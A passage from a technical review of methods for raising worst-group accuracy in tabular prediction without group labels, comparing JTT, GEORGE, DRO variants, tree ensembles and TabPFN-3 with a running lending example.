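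Kim and colleagues used chi-squared DRO to adjust a small part of TabPFN and tested whether more emphasis on high losses improves worst-group accuracy. On five tabular datasets, average worst-group accuracy was 47.3% with equal weights and 37.1% with the strongest emphasis. None of the four settings that emphasized high losses did better than equal weights, either on these datasets or on the ACS Income census data.

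### Training a second model on the first one's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT) replaces the size of the loss with a simpler signal, whether a first model got the row wrong. It has three steps:

1. Train a model in the standard way, but stop early or regularize it heavily.
2. List the training rows that this model misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on all the rows, counting each row on the list several times.

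The first model must not fit the training data too well, because a network that classifies every training example correctly, as one did with the bird photographs, leaves the list of misclassified examples empty.

JTT gives every listed row the same weight, so a single bad record can't dominate. If JTT counted mistakes five times, the wrongly recorded applicant in the table would get 28% of the weight, compared with 64% under chi-squared DRO. But every bad record whose label differs from the first model's prediction still ends up on the list.

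JTT works best when the worst-served group accounts for most of the mistakes. That is plausible for the bird photographs, where a model that relies on the background will mostly fail on birds in unusual places. But if the lender's model makes the same pattern of mistakes in training as in testing, only 90 of every 1,170 are in group D. Counting each mistake five times would raise D's share of the training weight from 3% to 4.5%, and no multiplier could raise it above 7.7%. Balancing with group labels would raise it to 25%.

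Tong and colleagues make the related objection that methods like this respond to how hard an outcome is to predict from the features and don't correct the imbalance in which kinds of people the data contain.

### Clustering within each outcome

GEORGE tries to recover the missing groups themselves and then treats them as if they were known. Kim and colleagues ran it on tables as follows:

1. Train a neural network in the standard way.
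2. Take each row's representation from the network's next-to-last layer.
3. Separate the rows by outcome, and cluster the representations within each outcome.
4. Treat each cluster as a group, and train a new network on these groups with group DRO.

Clustering within each outcome matters because a trained network's representations mostly separate one outcome from the other. Clustering all the rows together might only reproduce the outcomes.

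The method assumes that the first network gives members of the same group similar representations. If those representations don't capture what distinguishes group D, its members will be scattered across the clusters, and group DRO can't upweight them as a group.

The developer also has to choose the number of clusters. Kim and colleagues tried four values, keeping the other settings fixed, and averaged worst-group accuracy over five datasets. They clustered the rows with k-means, which assigns each row to the nearest cluster center, and with a Gaussian mixture, which also lets clusters differ in size and spread.

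| Clusters per outcome | K-means | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.8% | 65.3% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| 8 | 44.5% | 46.1% |

Results dropped by almost 20 points when the number of k-means clusters increased from two to four, probably because the clusters were smaller and group DRO concentrated on a few rows that were unusually noisy or hard to predict. Results also varied much more across training seeds with eight clusters than with two, with standard deviations of 9.5 and 1.2 points.

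Developers can use the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters without group labels. For each row, the score compares the average distance to the other rows in its cluster with the average distance to the rows in the nearest other cluster. A high score means the clusters are compact and well separated, but they may not match any group an auditor would care about.

### Giving more weight to sparse regions

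Latent score-based reweighting, a method from Tong and colleagues, gives more weight to rows in sparse parts of the data. It identifies these underrepresented rows without using the model's errors.

Counting neighbors in the original table would work poorly, because tables mix numbers with categories and the distances between rows mean little when there are many columns. The method therefore takes a longer route:

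1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each row into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the row from them. These lists form the latent space.
2. Train a score-based model of the joint distribution of features and outcomes in this space. A score is a vector that points in the direction in which the density of the data rises fastest.
3. Compare each row's score vector with those of its neighbors, and estimate from their similarity how dense the data are around that row.
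4. Give rows in sparse regions more weight.
5. Train a classifier on the latent representations with these weights.

A bell-shaped cloud of points shows how the third step can reveal density. Far from the center, where points are rare, neighboring points have score vectors in roughly the same direction, toward the center. Near the center, where points are common, neighbors can lie on opposite sides of it, so their score vectors differ in direction.

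The method assumes that the worst-served people are in sparse regions. This is reasonable for a small group with distinctive records, but it fails if D's applicants have much the same recorded features as everyone else and default for different reasons. Incorrect records can also still get extra weight. Because the density covers features and outcomes together, someone with excellent credit and a falsely recorded default will look rare.

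This method is also slow to train. On the same hardware, Kim and colleagues needed an average of 86 minutes per result, compared with 77 seconds for GEORGE.

### Results on tables

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues published a comparison of methods on five datasets covering census incomes, bank marketing, credit card defaults, online shopping and taxi rides. They also tested the methods within three US states on ACS Income. They ran standard training, GEORGE and group DRO themselves, and took the other results from Tong and colleagues. Both measures are computed on groups defined by an attribute and the label, then averaged over attributes. A coin toss would score about 50% on either measure.

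| Method | Five datasets, mean group accuracy | Five datasets, worst-group accuracy | ACS Income, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training of a neural network | 72.1% | 44.7% | 63.7% |
| CVaR | 69.1% | 45.6% | 66.4% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 70.0% | 47.8% | 65.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 69.7% | 47.2% | 62.3% |
| Latent score-based reweighting | 70.8% | 51.7% | 69.0% |
| GEORGE with k-means | 72.7% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
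| Group DRO with true groups | 76.5% | 71.8% | 78.0% |

Methods that rely on losses or mistakes gained only 1 to 3 points in worst-group accuracy on the five datasets, and they lost 2 to 3 points in mean group accuracy. Latent score-based reweighting gained 7 points in worst-group accuracy. It beat standard training by 6 to 11 points on four of the datasets and did slightly worse on the fifth, bank marketing.

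On the five datasets, GEORGE achieved about two-thirds of the gain that group DRO made with true groups. On ACS Income, it achieved only about 7% of that gain, and latent score-based reweighting achieved 37%. Neither method is therefore a reliable substitute for group labels.

GEORGE's large gains may have little to do with finding hidden groups. GEORGE clusters examples within each outcome, so group DRO can put more weight on the rare outcome even if the clusters are meaningless. On the five datasets, mean group accuracy was almost the same as with standard training, so GEORGE mostly shifted accuracy from better-served groups to worse-served ones. Lowering a conventional network's decision threshold can have a similar effect, so it would be useful to add that baseline, which the comparison lacks.

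Clustering alone doesn't explain the gains either. Kim and colleagues tested two other methods with the same numbers of clusters as GEORGE. BPA weights clusters by their size and recent loss, and SPARE clusters a network's early outputs and samples small clusters more often. Both had a worst-group accuracy of about 52% on the five datasets.

Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that balancing outcomes helps. They compared methods on 12 image, text and clinical datasets, with no group labels in training or validation. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for standard training, 57.8% for CVaR and 60.1% for JTT. Resampling to make the outcomes equally common gave 64.3%, and group DRO with the outcomes as groups gave 64.5%. Training a network normally and then retraining its last layer on balanced data gave the best result, 66.2%.

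The improvements came mainly from datasets in which one outcome was rare or an attribute was a misleading clue to the outcome. Existing methods helped little when a group was simply uncommon, and did no better than standard training when it was missing from the training data. These methods are unlikely to help D much if its only problem is that the lender has few applicants from it.

### Latent mixtures and robust pretraining

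Sometimes a developer has recorded attributes such as sex, race and income but doesn't know which combinations matter. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ROME, a method for this case that learns the groups and the predictions together.

The main version of ROME has several "expert" networks, which see only the non-sensitive features. A separate gating network reads the sensitive attributes and decides how much each expert contributes to a person's prediction. Training minimizes

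(1 − α) · average loss + α · largest loss of any learned group

where a person can belong partly to several groups. The main experiments set α to 0.05, so the average still dominates.

On three datasets with numerical outcomes, the better of ROME's two neural versions reduced the worst group's squared error by 2% to 11% compared with the best competitor that didn't use sensitive attributes to make predictions. The comparison favors ROME because its gating network uses those attributes for every prediction. An ordinary network with unrestricted access to them did about as well as ROME on two of the datasets and worse on the third. A simpler version of ROME, which fits a mixture of linear regressions, worked in simulations but sometimes failed to converge on real data or gave every group nearly the same model.

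ROME could suit a developer who is allowed to use sensitive attributes to identify groups but not to predict outcomes directly. The law may not accept this distinction, though, because two people who differ only in race could still receive different predictions.

Another idea is to make the representation more robust before training on any outcomes. In *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data*, Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov (2024) pretrain a network to fill in hidden cells of a table. They then make a specialized copy of the network for each categorical column, either by giving more weight to rows where the network filled in that column wrongly, as in JTT, or by retraining on a sample balanced across the column's values. For a new row, they use the copy whose column is hardest to reconstruct.

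The balanced version raised AUC over ordinary pretraining by 14% on bank marketing data and 25% on census data, and it also beat the version based on JTT. These results cover all rows together, so they are evidence of better overall predictions but provide little evidence about the worst group. The approach is promising, but it has been tested on only two datasets and remains largely untested for improving worst-group performance.

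### Choosing a model without group labels

Every method here has settings to choose, such as CVaR's fraction, JTT's multiplier and GEORGE's number of clusters, and developers must also decide when to stop training. If they make these choices by comparing worst-group accuracy on validation data, they need group labels for that data. Yang and colleagues found that almost all leading methods depended on group labels in this way, including several promoted as working without them.

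They also tested the case where group labels really are missing. On six datasets, they used different criteria to decide when to stop training and compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with the best that any stopping point could give.

| Selection criterion | Average loss in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 2.7 points |
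| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 2.7 points |
| Highest worst-class F1 score | 5.1 points |
| Highest AUC | 8.4 points |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 points |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy for the outcome the model predicts less well. For the lender, it is the lower of recall and specificity over all applicants, so it needs no group labels. Without labeled validation data, Idrissi and colleagues used average accuracy, the worst criterion in the table, which helps explain why they found such large losses.

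The substitute works well when the worst group is defined partly by a rare outcome, but it can miss a failure confined to a small attribute group. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 validation applicants default, 60 of them in D. Doubling recall in D from 30% to 60% would identify 18 more defaulters and raise overall recall by only 1.2 points, which is about the size of the sampling error. The lender could therefore easily pick a model that doesn't improve recall in D.

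Kim and colleagues select models by worst-group accuracy over estimated clusters in the validation data. This can detect failures within an outcome, but if the clusters miss a group in training, they will usually miss it in validation too. Kim and colleagues suspect such a mismatch between clusters and groups in one test of their method for adapting TabPFN, where worst-group accuracy fell from 71.9% to 66.4%.

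They chose the standard network by its overall validation accuracy and GEORGE by its accuracy on its worst cluster, and each cluster contains only one outcome. Some of GEORGE's 18-point lead on the five datasets may therefore come from a better selection rule. It would be fairer to choose both models by worst-class accuracy.

If the lender can collect group membership for only some applicants, it should start with a few hundred from each group in the validation set. It could then train models with any of these methods, alongside a standard model with an adjusted threshold, and compare their accuracy for D directly. With 300 applicants from D, a 95% interval would extend about 5 points either way, which is narrow enough to detect a gain as large as GEORGE's but not one as small as JTT's.

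## Tree ensembles compared with robust and fairness-aware training

Most robust training methods began as ways to train neural networks, and their developers usually compared them with other neural networks. A lender with a table of applicants needs to know whether these methods beat a tree ensemble trained in the standard way. Gardner and colleagues tested this in 2022 and found that the robust methods mostly did not outperform the tree ensembles.

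### Eight datasets and 17 kinds of model

The datasets ranged from German Credit, with 1,000 people, to ACS Income, with 499,350. Each had two yes-or-no attributes, such as sex and whether a person is White, which gave four attribute groups. Gardner and colleagues trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model:

- Four tree ensembles with standard training: XGBoost, LightGBM, random forests and GBM, an older form of gradient boosting.
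- Seven robust methods, all applied to neural networks. These were CVaR and chi-squared DRO, a trimmed (DORO) version of each, group DRO, marginal DRO, and a penalty on the variance of the losses.
- Three fairness-aware methods, all combined with GBM. One transforms the features to hide group membership, one limits disparity during training, and one changes the finished predictions to satisfy equalized odds.
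- Three baselines with standard training: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network.

The next table gives the highest worst-group accuracy that any configuration reached, for five of the 17. LARC contains student records from the University of Michigan, and BRFSS is the health survey mentioned earlier.

| Dataset | LightGBM | Standard network | Group DRO | Variance penalty | GBM with disparity limit |
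|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 79.8% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| ACS Public Coverage | 74.5% | 73.8% | 71.8% | 73.9% | 74.2% |
| BRFSS | 87.0% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| LARC | 73.9% | 72.1% | 70.2% | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| Adult | 83.7% | 81.4% | 80.7% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| COMPAS | 71.8% | 71.5% | 68.2% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Communities and Crime | 83.6% | 78.7% | 81.6% | 82.0% | 80.3% |
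| German Credit | 84.2% | 75.0% | 78.9% | 77.4% | 84.2% |

LightGBM had or tied for the highest score among the 17 methods on six of the eight datasets. XGBoost was within a point of LightGBM on every dataset except German Credit. On ACS Income, ACS Public Coverage and LARC, XGBoost beat both group DRO and chi-squared DRO by a statistically significant margin in both overall and worst-group accuracy.

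Gardner and colleagues name two exceptions where another method had the best worst-group accuracy: DORO with CVaR on Adult, and the disparity limit on Communities and Crime. Neither lead was statistically significant, and both occurred at settings that did not give the method its best overall accuracy. This account doesn't match the supplement's table of best scores, where the disparity limit leads on Adult, with DORO at 81.0%, and DORO ties with the trees on Communities and Crime at 83.6%. The two names may have been switched. The table also shows a third exception, the variance penalty on COMPAS. These leads are at most 1.1 points, small enough to be sampling error, so they don't change the main result.

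Some methods did much worse than the table suggests. On ACS Income, CVaR training reached only 58.2% accuracy in the worst group, while DORO reached 78.8%. This fits the earlier point that CVaR puts too much weight on wrong or unpredictable outcomes, but the two methods also used different software, so DORO's trimming may not explain the whole difference. Adjusting GBM's predictions after training to satisfy equalized odds cut its worst-group accuracy on LARC from 73.4% to 63.2%. The fairness-aware methods were designed to achieve parity between groups rather than high worst-group accuracy.

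### Is it the trees or the training?

Gardner and colleagues applied the robust losses only to neural networks, so their XGBoost and group DRO models differ in both model type and training objective. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two.

Their detailed scores also include a network with standard training, which makes it possible to partly separate the effect of the model type from that of the training method. Group DRO did worse than the standard network on five of the eight datasets. Among the five largest, it did better only on BRFSS, by 0.1 points. LightGBM beat the standard network on all eight, by 0.7 to 2.3 points on the five largest. On LARC, for example, about half of LightGBM's 3.7-point lead over group DRO came from using trees instead of a network, and the other half from group DRO making the network worse.

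The variance penalty did better than standard training of the same network on every dataset. But it had 15 times as many configurations to choose from, and its weakest setting is almost the same as standard training. The disparity limit did at least as well as plain GBM on all eight datasets, with gains of up to 1.2 points on the five largest, but it also had more configurations to choose from, ten times as many.

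The results are good evidence against replacing a tree ensemble with one of these robust networks. The study did not test robust training on trees, so it doesn't show whether that would help. MixMax, a later method that applies group DRO to XGBoost, produced clear gains mainly when the model had few features.

### Picking the winners on the test data

The number of configurations matters because Gardner and colleagues summarized each kind of model by its best configurations. They plotted the overall and worst-group accuracy of every configuration and drew a frontier around the best ones, meant to show the highest worst-group accuracy available at each level of overall accuracy. The frontier joins these configurations with straight lines, and a developer could reach the points between them only by choosing at random between two models for each person.

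The scores behind these frontiers appear to come from the test data. Gardner and colleagues say the frontier covers all configurations, attribute irregularities in the plots to small test sets, and report the "best observed" score in their tables. None of this involves choosing a configuration on validation data and then testing it once.

Picking the highest of many test scores makes a method look better than it is, just as reporting the lowest of many groups makes a model look worse. The effect grows with the number of attempts and shrinks with the size of the test set. German Credit has only 100 test rows in four groups, so one more correct prediction can raise a group's accuracy by several points. If 20 models each had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 90% on average on a group of 25 people. Real configurations share many mistakes, which makes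 the effect smaller, but LightGBM had 12,544 configurations and group DRO had 1,620.

The supplement also reports results for trees with default settings, which were not selected using test scores. This allows a stricter comparison between untuned XGBoost and the best group DRO configuration.

| Dataset | XGBoost, default settings | Group DRO, best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 79.7% | 78.3% |
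| ACS Public Coverage | 73.5% | 71.8% |
| BRFSS | 83.3% | 85.5% |
| LARC | 72.8% | 70.2% |
| Adult | 83.4% | 80.7% |
| COMPAS | 65.4% | 68.2% |
| Communities and Crime | 75.4% | 81.6% |
| German Credit | 55.0% | 78.9% |

XGBoost still beats group DRO on four of the five large datasets. Selection on the test data can't explain that lead, because it favors group DRO. XGBoost loses on the three small datasets, sometimes badly. The selection accounts for part of that gap, and XGBoost's default settings may also overfit small tables. Either way, the small datasets are weak evidence for trees, and a lender with only a thousand records should tune its model and use cross-validation.

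### An easy set of groups

The choice of groups also favored standard training in this comparison. On the five largest datasets, LightGBM's best worst-group accuracy was only 1 to 5 points below its best overall accuracy. With a gap this small, almost anything that improves overall accuracy will also help the worst group, and a method that focuses on that group has little to gain.

Small gaps are likely here for three reasons. Each attribute had only two values, which can hide poor results for one minority. The models could also use the attributes as features, which let a flexible model learn a different rule for each group. Finally, in five of the eight datasets, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the largest demographic group transferred well to the smallest, which leaves little for reweighting the groups to improve.

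Finer groups might have produced larger gaps, and defining groups by label as well as attribute changes the ranking. With groups defined this way, Kim and colleagues found that XGBoost scored 46.0%, barely above a standard network and far below group DRO.

### Choosing a model by accuracy or by CVaR

Gardner and colleagues examined whether choosing among hundreds of trained configurations by one score also gives a good result on another. For each dataset and method, they measured the correlation between pairs of scores across configurations. The median correlation was 0.87 for overall and worst-group accuracy, as mentioned earlier, 0.99 for CVaR and its trimmed version, and 0.79 for two measures of parity. Correlations between scores of different kinds, such as CVaR and accuracy, were mostly weak or inconsistent.

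The 0.87 correlation is partly due to overall accuracy being an average that includes the worst group. A search over many settings also produces some very poor models, which do badly on both scores and raise the correlation. The figure is therefore good evidence that the most accurate configuration won't perform terribly on the worst group, but weaker evidence about the order of the best few, which a developer needs for the final choice. The lender should still compare its last few candidates group by group.

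Choosing models by CVaR was much riskier. When Gardner and colleagues picked the chi-squared DRO or group DRO model with the best CVaR, its worst-group accuracy was significantly lower than that of the most accurate model of the same kind. Worst-group accuracy dropped little for XGBoost, because its configurations with the best CVaR were also among the most accurate.

As an earlier example showed, CVaR can favor predicting 50% for everyone over accurate risk estimates, because that prediction never produces a large loss. Robust training can push a network toward such cautious predictions. Standard training does not move trees in that direction, because cautious predictions would raise their average loss. This probably explains much of the difference, although Gardner and colleagues did not test this explanation.

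They conclude that a guarantee about a robust loss applies to little beyond that loss. For attribute groups like these, overall accuracy is a reasonable substitute for worst-group accuracy when the validation set has no group labels.

### What the search costs

Trees were also cheaper to train and needed less tuning. On ACS Income, Gardner and colleagues report that about 12,000 XGBoost runs took one CPU-day, while 3,250 runs of chi-squared DRO took 58 GPU-days. That is about 7 seconds per run for XGBoost and 26 minutes for DRO. At the cloud prices they used, $3.07 an hour for a CPU and $7.20 for a GPU, the XGBoost runs would cost about $74 and the DRO runs about $10,000.

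The 12,000 runs may have been of LightGBM rather than XGBoost, because the list of settings has 12,544 configurations for LightGBM and only 1,944 for XGBoost. Even if the CPU-day covered only 1,944 XGBoost runs, each would have cost about 4 cents, compared with $3 for a DRO run. Prices have changed since 2022, but a developer with a fixed budget could still try many more tree ensembles than robust networks.

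In Gardner and colleagues' experiments, the performance of tree ensembles also fell more slowly between the best configuration and worse ones. With trees, a developer who can do only a few dozen runs is therefore less likely to end up with a bad model.

### Patient records

A second study from 2022, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), compares ways of training the same kinds of neural network, which separates the effect of the objective from that of the model. The networks predicted death, long stays and readmission from hospital records. The largest of the three databases covered 212,140 patients at Stanford, and the other two covered 21,139 and 30,680 patients in intensive care. The study grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time.

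Their starting point was a network trained in the standard way on all patients. They compared it with four alternatives:

1. A separate model for each group.
2. Training batches with equal numbers from every group.
3. Standard training, but stopping and choosing settings according to the worst group's loss or AUC.
4. Group DRO, in five versions.

One version of group DRO adjusts for the effect of base rates on log loss by subtracting the loss of a model that always predicts the group's base rate. A group therefore gets extra weight only if the network does badly relative to that model. Another version sets the weights by each group's AUC.

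The standard model performed better for some groups than for others, which left room for improvement, at least in principle. In predicting deaths in the Stanford hospital, it had an AUC of 0.83 overall, 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. By age, its AUC ranged from 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44 down to 0.73 for both the youngest and the oldest groups.

Pfohl and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, the alternatives did not improve on standard training for all patients together, for each group or for the worst group. Most of the exceptions were small gains in calibration. With balanced batches, for instance, the average error in predicted risk for Black patients fell from 0.65 percentage points to about 0.3. Group DRO slightly improved calibration for the oldest patients but made results worse for some younger groups. Of the versions of group DRO, the one based on AUC worsened results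 the most and the one with the base-rate correction the least. The simpler alternatives usually did better than group DRO.

Pfohl and colleagues' evaluation was stricter than the one on trees. They chose settings on validation data, scored the chosen models on separate patients, and calculated intervals for the difference between two models on the same patients. But their search put group DRO at a disadvantage. They fixed the network's size, learning rate and dropout, a form of regularization, at the values that worked best for standard training, and tuned only the settings specific to DRO. Group DRO often needs much stronger regularization than standard training, so it might have done better if they had tuned all of these settings for it.

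The study could also have missed real gains in small groups. Among the 24,638 Stanford patients aged 18 to 29, about 170 died in hospital, with about 40 of those deaths in the test set. The 95% interval for the AUC in that group ran from 0.64 to 0.80. Pfohl and colleagues note that they did not combine attributes to define groups, and that the benefits might be larger with smaller datasets or more extreme imbalance. They recommend collecting data on more patients from the affected groups, or adding new features that make the outcome easier to predict.

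### Training in one place and predicting in another

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), by the same three researchers as the comparison of trees, tests a harder case, in which the group of interest is missing from the training data. Each of its 15 prediction tasks holds out part of the population. For example, a model might be trained to predict voting using data from every part of the United States except the South, then tested on Southerners. In-distribution accuracy is measured on new people from the training population, and out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on the held-out population.

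The study covers 19 methods, including trees, specialized tabular networks, DRO and six domain generalization methods, which try to learn patterns that hold across several training populations. The researchers gave each method 100 tuning attempts and chose the final model by its accuracy on in-distribution validation data, which avoids selecting models on the test set.

No method consistently beat the tree ensembles. CatBoost came closest to being best everywhere, averaging 99.4% of the highest out-of-distribution accuracy that any method reached on each task. This result is more impressive because, when a dataset could plausibly be split in several ways, the researchers chose the split on which XGBoost and LightGBM lost the most accuracy. That choice also makes the benchmark's average drop in accuracy larger than a developer should expect on an ordinary table.

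The study reports that robust methods can reduce the gap between the two accuracies, but only by lowering in-distribution accuracy. Most of this reduction disappears when the methods are compared on the same tasks. The averages for group DRO and the domain generalization methods leave out one task, about students at new schools, because it has too many training populations. The averages for trees and standard networks include that task, which has by far the largest gap, about 35 points. The next table uses only the nine tasks that all these methods completed.

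| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 points |
| XGBoost | 84.9% | 80.5% | 4.5 points |
| LightGBM | 84.7% | 80.3% | 4.4 points |
| Standard network | 83.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 points |
| DRO without groups | 83.3% | 79.4% | 3.9 points |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 points |
| DeepCORAL (domain generalization) | 82.4% | 77.7% | 4.7 points |
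| VREx (domain generalization) | 78.6% | 72.0% | 6.6 points |

On equal terms, group DRO and DRO without groups have about the same gap as a standard network and slightly lower accuracy on both measures. The two domain generalization methods are worse throughout. On voting, diabetes and hospital readmission, VREx was exactly as accurate as a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

The researchers also tried group DRO with three stronger networks on five of the tasks. They found little or no evidence that it reduced the gap, and suggest it may mainly help weak networks. This partly answers the question that the 2022 comparison left open, although none of the three was an ordinary tree ensemble.

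### How far overall accuracy can be trusted

TableShift also found a roughly linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81 over all tasks and methods. If this relation holds, a developer can improve accuracy on an unseen population simply by building a model that is more accurate in distribution.

The correlation of 0.81 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it mixes differences between methods with differences between tasks. Some outcomes are rare in both populations, and any model will have high accuracy on them. In the task on lead poisoning in children, all 12 methods scored 97.1% in distribution and 92.0% out of distribution, which is what a model would get by predicting that no child has a raised lead level. The outcome rates published with the benchmark imply that a rule that always predicts the training population's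 more common outcome would have a correlation of about 0.84 across the 15 tasks, so models could reach 0.81 without having learned anything.

Differences in outcome rates also explain some of the largest gaps. In a task on home equity loans, 25.5% of borrowers in the training population fell seriously behind on payments, compared with 56.9% in the held-out population. Eight of the 12 methods, including XGBoost, did no better than predicting that no borrower would fall behind. Their accuracy fell from 74.5% to 43.1% because more borrowers in the held-out population did.

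Comparing methods on the same tasks is more informative, and the relation still holds there. The eight methods in the table above rank in the same order in both columns. This gives a lender choosing between kinds of model a reason to start with the one that predicts best overall.

The relation can break down when a model relies on a shortcut that works for the majority group. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six image datasets, with a large majority group and a small minority group in the training data. Accuracy in one group plotted against accuracy in the other formed a curve instead of a straight line. The curve was strongest in datasets with a misleading clue, such as photographs in which most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. In some of these datasets, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the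 minority because they relied more on the background.

Liang and colleagues did not use tabular data, but the same thing could happen there. If postcode predicts default well for most applicants but badly for a few, a more accurate model might rely on postcode more and make worse predictions for those few. The 2022 comparison probably would not have detected this kind of failure, because each of its attribute groups included both people the shortcut helps and people it hurts.

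### Evidence since 2023

Later work has mostly been narrower. *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of the WhyShift study, focuses on DRO and methods for imbalanced data, with 60,000 configurations on five tabular datasets. It argues that a method has to suit the particular shift, so a ranking from one kind of shift may not hold for another. This caveat applies to both the success of trees and the failure of DRO.

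Some newer evidence also favors robust training. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) introduces ALSO, an optimizer that adjusts the weights on training data as it trains a network. Its developers tested it on 14 tabular datasets chosen for their changes over time or place, rare outcomes or extreme values. With a strong tabular network, ALSO outperformed standard training and four other DRO algorithms on most of them. The main comparison is between ways of training one network, scored on whole test sets, so it doesn't show whether ALSO would beat a tree ensemble or help the worst group.

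A better test would train trees and networks with both standard and robust objectives, try the same number of settings for each combination, and choose among them on validation data. It would also need finer groups than the four in the 2022 study, and enough test rows in each to detect a difference of 1 or 2 points. None of the three large comparisons does all of this, and none includes a tabular foundation model. Until someone runs that test, a tuned tree ensemble is a sensible baseline for attribute groups, and any robust method should have to beat it on the lender's own data.

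## Pretrained tabular models judged by their worst group

The large comparisons of trees and robust networks left out tabular foundation models, which now lead the standard benchmarks. Kim and colleagues filled much of this gap by measuring worst-group accuracy for TabPFN-3 and several similar models. They then developed a way to raise that accuracy without group labels.

### How TabPFN-3 uses labeled rows

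To use TabPFN-3, a lender supplies its past applicants with their outcomes, which form the context, and a new applicant, called the query. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes three stages:

1. The model encodes each column separately, using the distribution of values in that column.
2. It combines the encoded values in each row into one list of numbers, the row's embedding.
3. It updates these embeddings by comparing the labeled rows with one another and the query with the labeled rows.

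The last part of the model, the decoder, turns the embeddings into a probability. It calculates a vector u from the query's embedding and a vector kᵢ, called a key, from the embedding of each labeled row i. The attention weight on row i is

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · u)

The weights add up to 1, and the predicted risk of default is the total weight on rows labeled as defaults. Prior Labs compares this to a soft nearest-neighbor search, in which the most similar rows count most but every row counts a little. The decoder does this calculation six times in parallel with different learned vectors and averages the results, as *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) also describes.

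The prediction is therefore a weighted average of recorded outcomes. If most of the labeled rows that resemble an applicant from a small group come from a larger group, the prediction will depend mainly on that larger group's outcomes.

### A simulated shortcut

Kim and colleagues simulated this problem with a binary attribute, a binary outcome and two features. The first feature predicted the attribute almost perfectly, and the second gave weaker evidence about the outcome. In training, the attribute matched the outcome in 90% of cases, so the two majority groups each had 45% of the rows and the two minority groups each had 5%. In the test data, all four groups were equally common, so the attribute no longer predicted the outcome.

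TabPFN-3's mean group accuracy was about 66% and its worst-group accuracy about 31%. These figures are close to those of the best possible classifier for the training mix. The published settings imply that this classifier would be about 97% accurate in the majority groups and 35% in the minority groups, for a mean of 66%. TabPFN-3 therefore learned well from its training rows, but their mix of groups no longer applied. A classifier that ignored the first feature would be about 80% accurate in every group.

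Kim and colleagues also prove that this kind of gap grows with the imbalance. Let group 1 have a share p of the training data and group 2 the rest, and let f_p be the model with the lowest average risk, p · R₁(f) + (1 − p) · R₂(f). For a larger share p′, the best model is f_p′. Each of the two models does at least as well as the other on its own mix. Adding those two inequalities and canceling the common terms gives

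R₂(f_p) − R₁(f_p) ≤ R₂(f_p′) − R₁(f_p′)

As group 1's share rises, group 2's risk relative to group 1's can therefore only stay the same or rise.

The attention weights reflect the imbalance too. For test cases from majority groups, the median share of attention on rows from the same group was 0.97. For minority cases it was 0.23, which is more than four times the group's 5% share of the rows but still leaves most of the weight on other groups.

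### Results on real tables

On the five datasets used earlier to compare methods without group labels, foundation models were only slightly better than trees. The scores use groups defined by an attribute and the outcome, and are averaged over attributes.

| Model | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| TabICL | 73.6% | 47.5% |
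| TabPFN-3 | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 74.4% | 49.3% |

TabPFN-3's worst-group accuracy ranged from 31.1% on credit card defaults to 58.3% on online shopping. Its successor, TabPFN-3.5, gained only 1.3 points on average. Better pretraining has so far done little for worst-group accuracy, which fits the simulation, where a model that predicts better for the training mix still favors the groups and outcomes common in it.

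### Adapting 8,320 parameters

Kim and colleagues' method changes how much weight TabPFN-3 gives to each labeled row. Before the decoder compares a query with the keys, it multiplies each of the 64 numbers in the query vector by a factor that a small network calculates from that vector. The network has two layers, each with 64 × 64 weights and 64 constants, for a total of 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. The method retrains only these parameters.

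Suppose there are only two labeled rows, one for a borrower from a large group who repaid and one for a borrower from a small group who defaulted. Their keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query vector is (2, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, so the first row gets 73% of the attention and the predicted risk of default is 27%. If the network multiplies the query vector by (0.5, 1.5) and leaves both rows' embeddings unchanged, the scores become 1 and 1.5, and the predicted risk rises to 62%.

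The version that uses group DRO works as follows:

1. Give TabPFN-3 the whole training set as context and extract an embedding for each training row.
2. Separate the rows by outcome and cluster the embeddings within each outcome, as in GEORGE. The silhouette score chose two clusters per outcome on every dataset, so there were four estimated groups.
3. Keep 70% of the training rows as a fixed context and set the other 30% aside.
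4. Predict the outcomes of the rows set aside, and calculate the average loss in each estimated group.
5. Increase the weights of the groups with larger losses, then adjust the 8,320 parameters to reduce the weighted loss.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 up to 1,000 times, and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy over estimated groups in a separate validation set.

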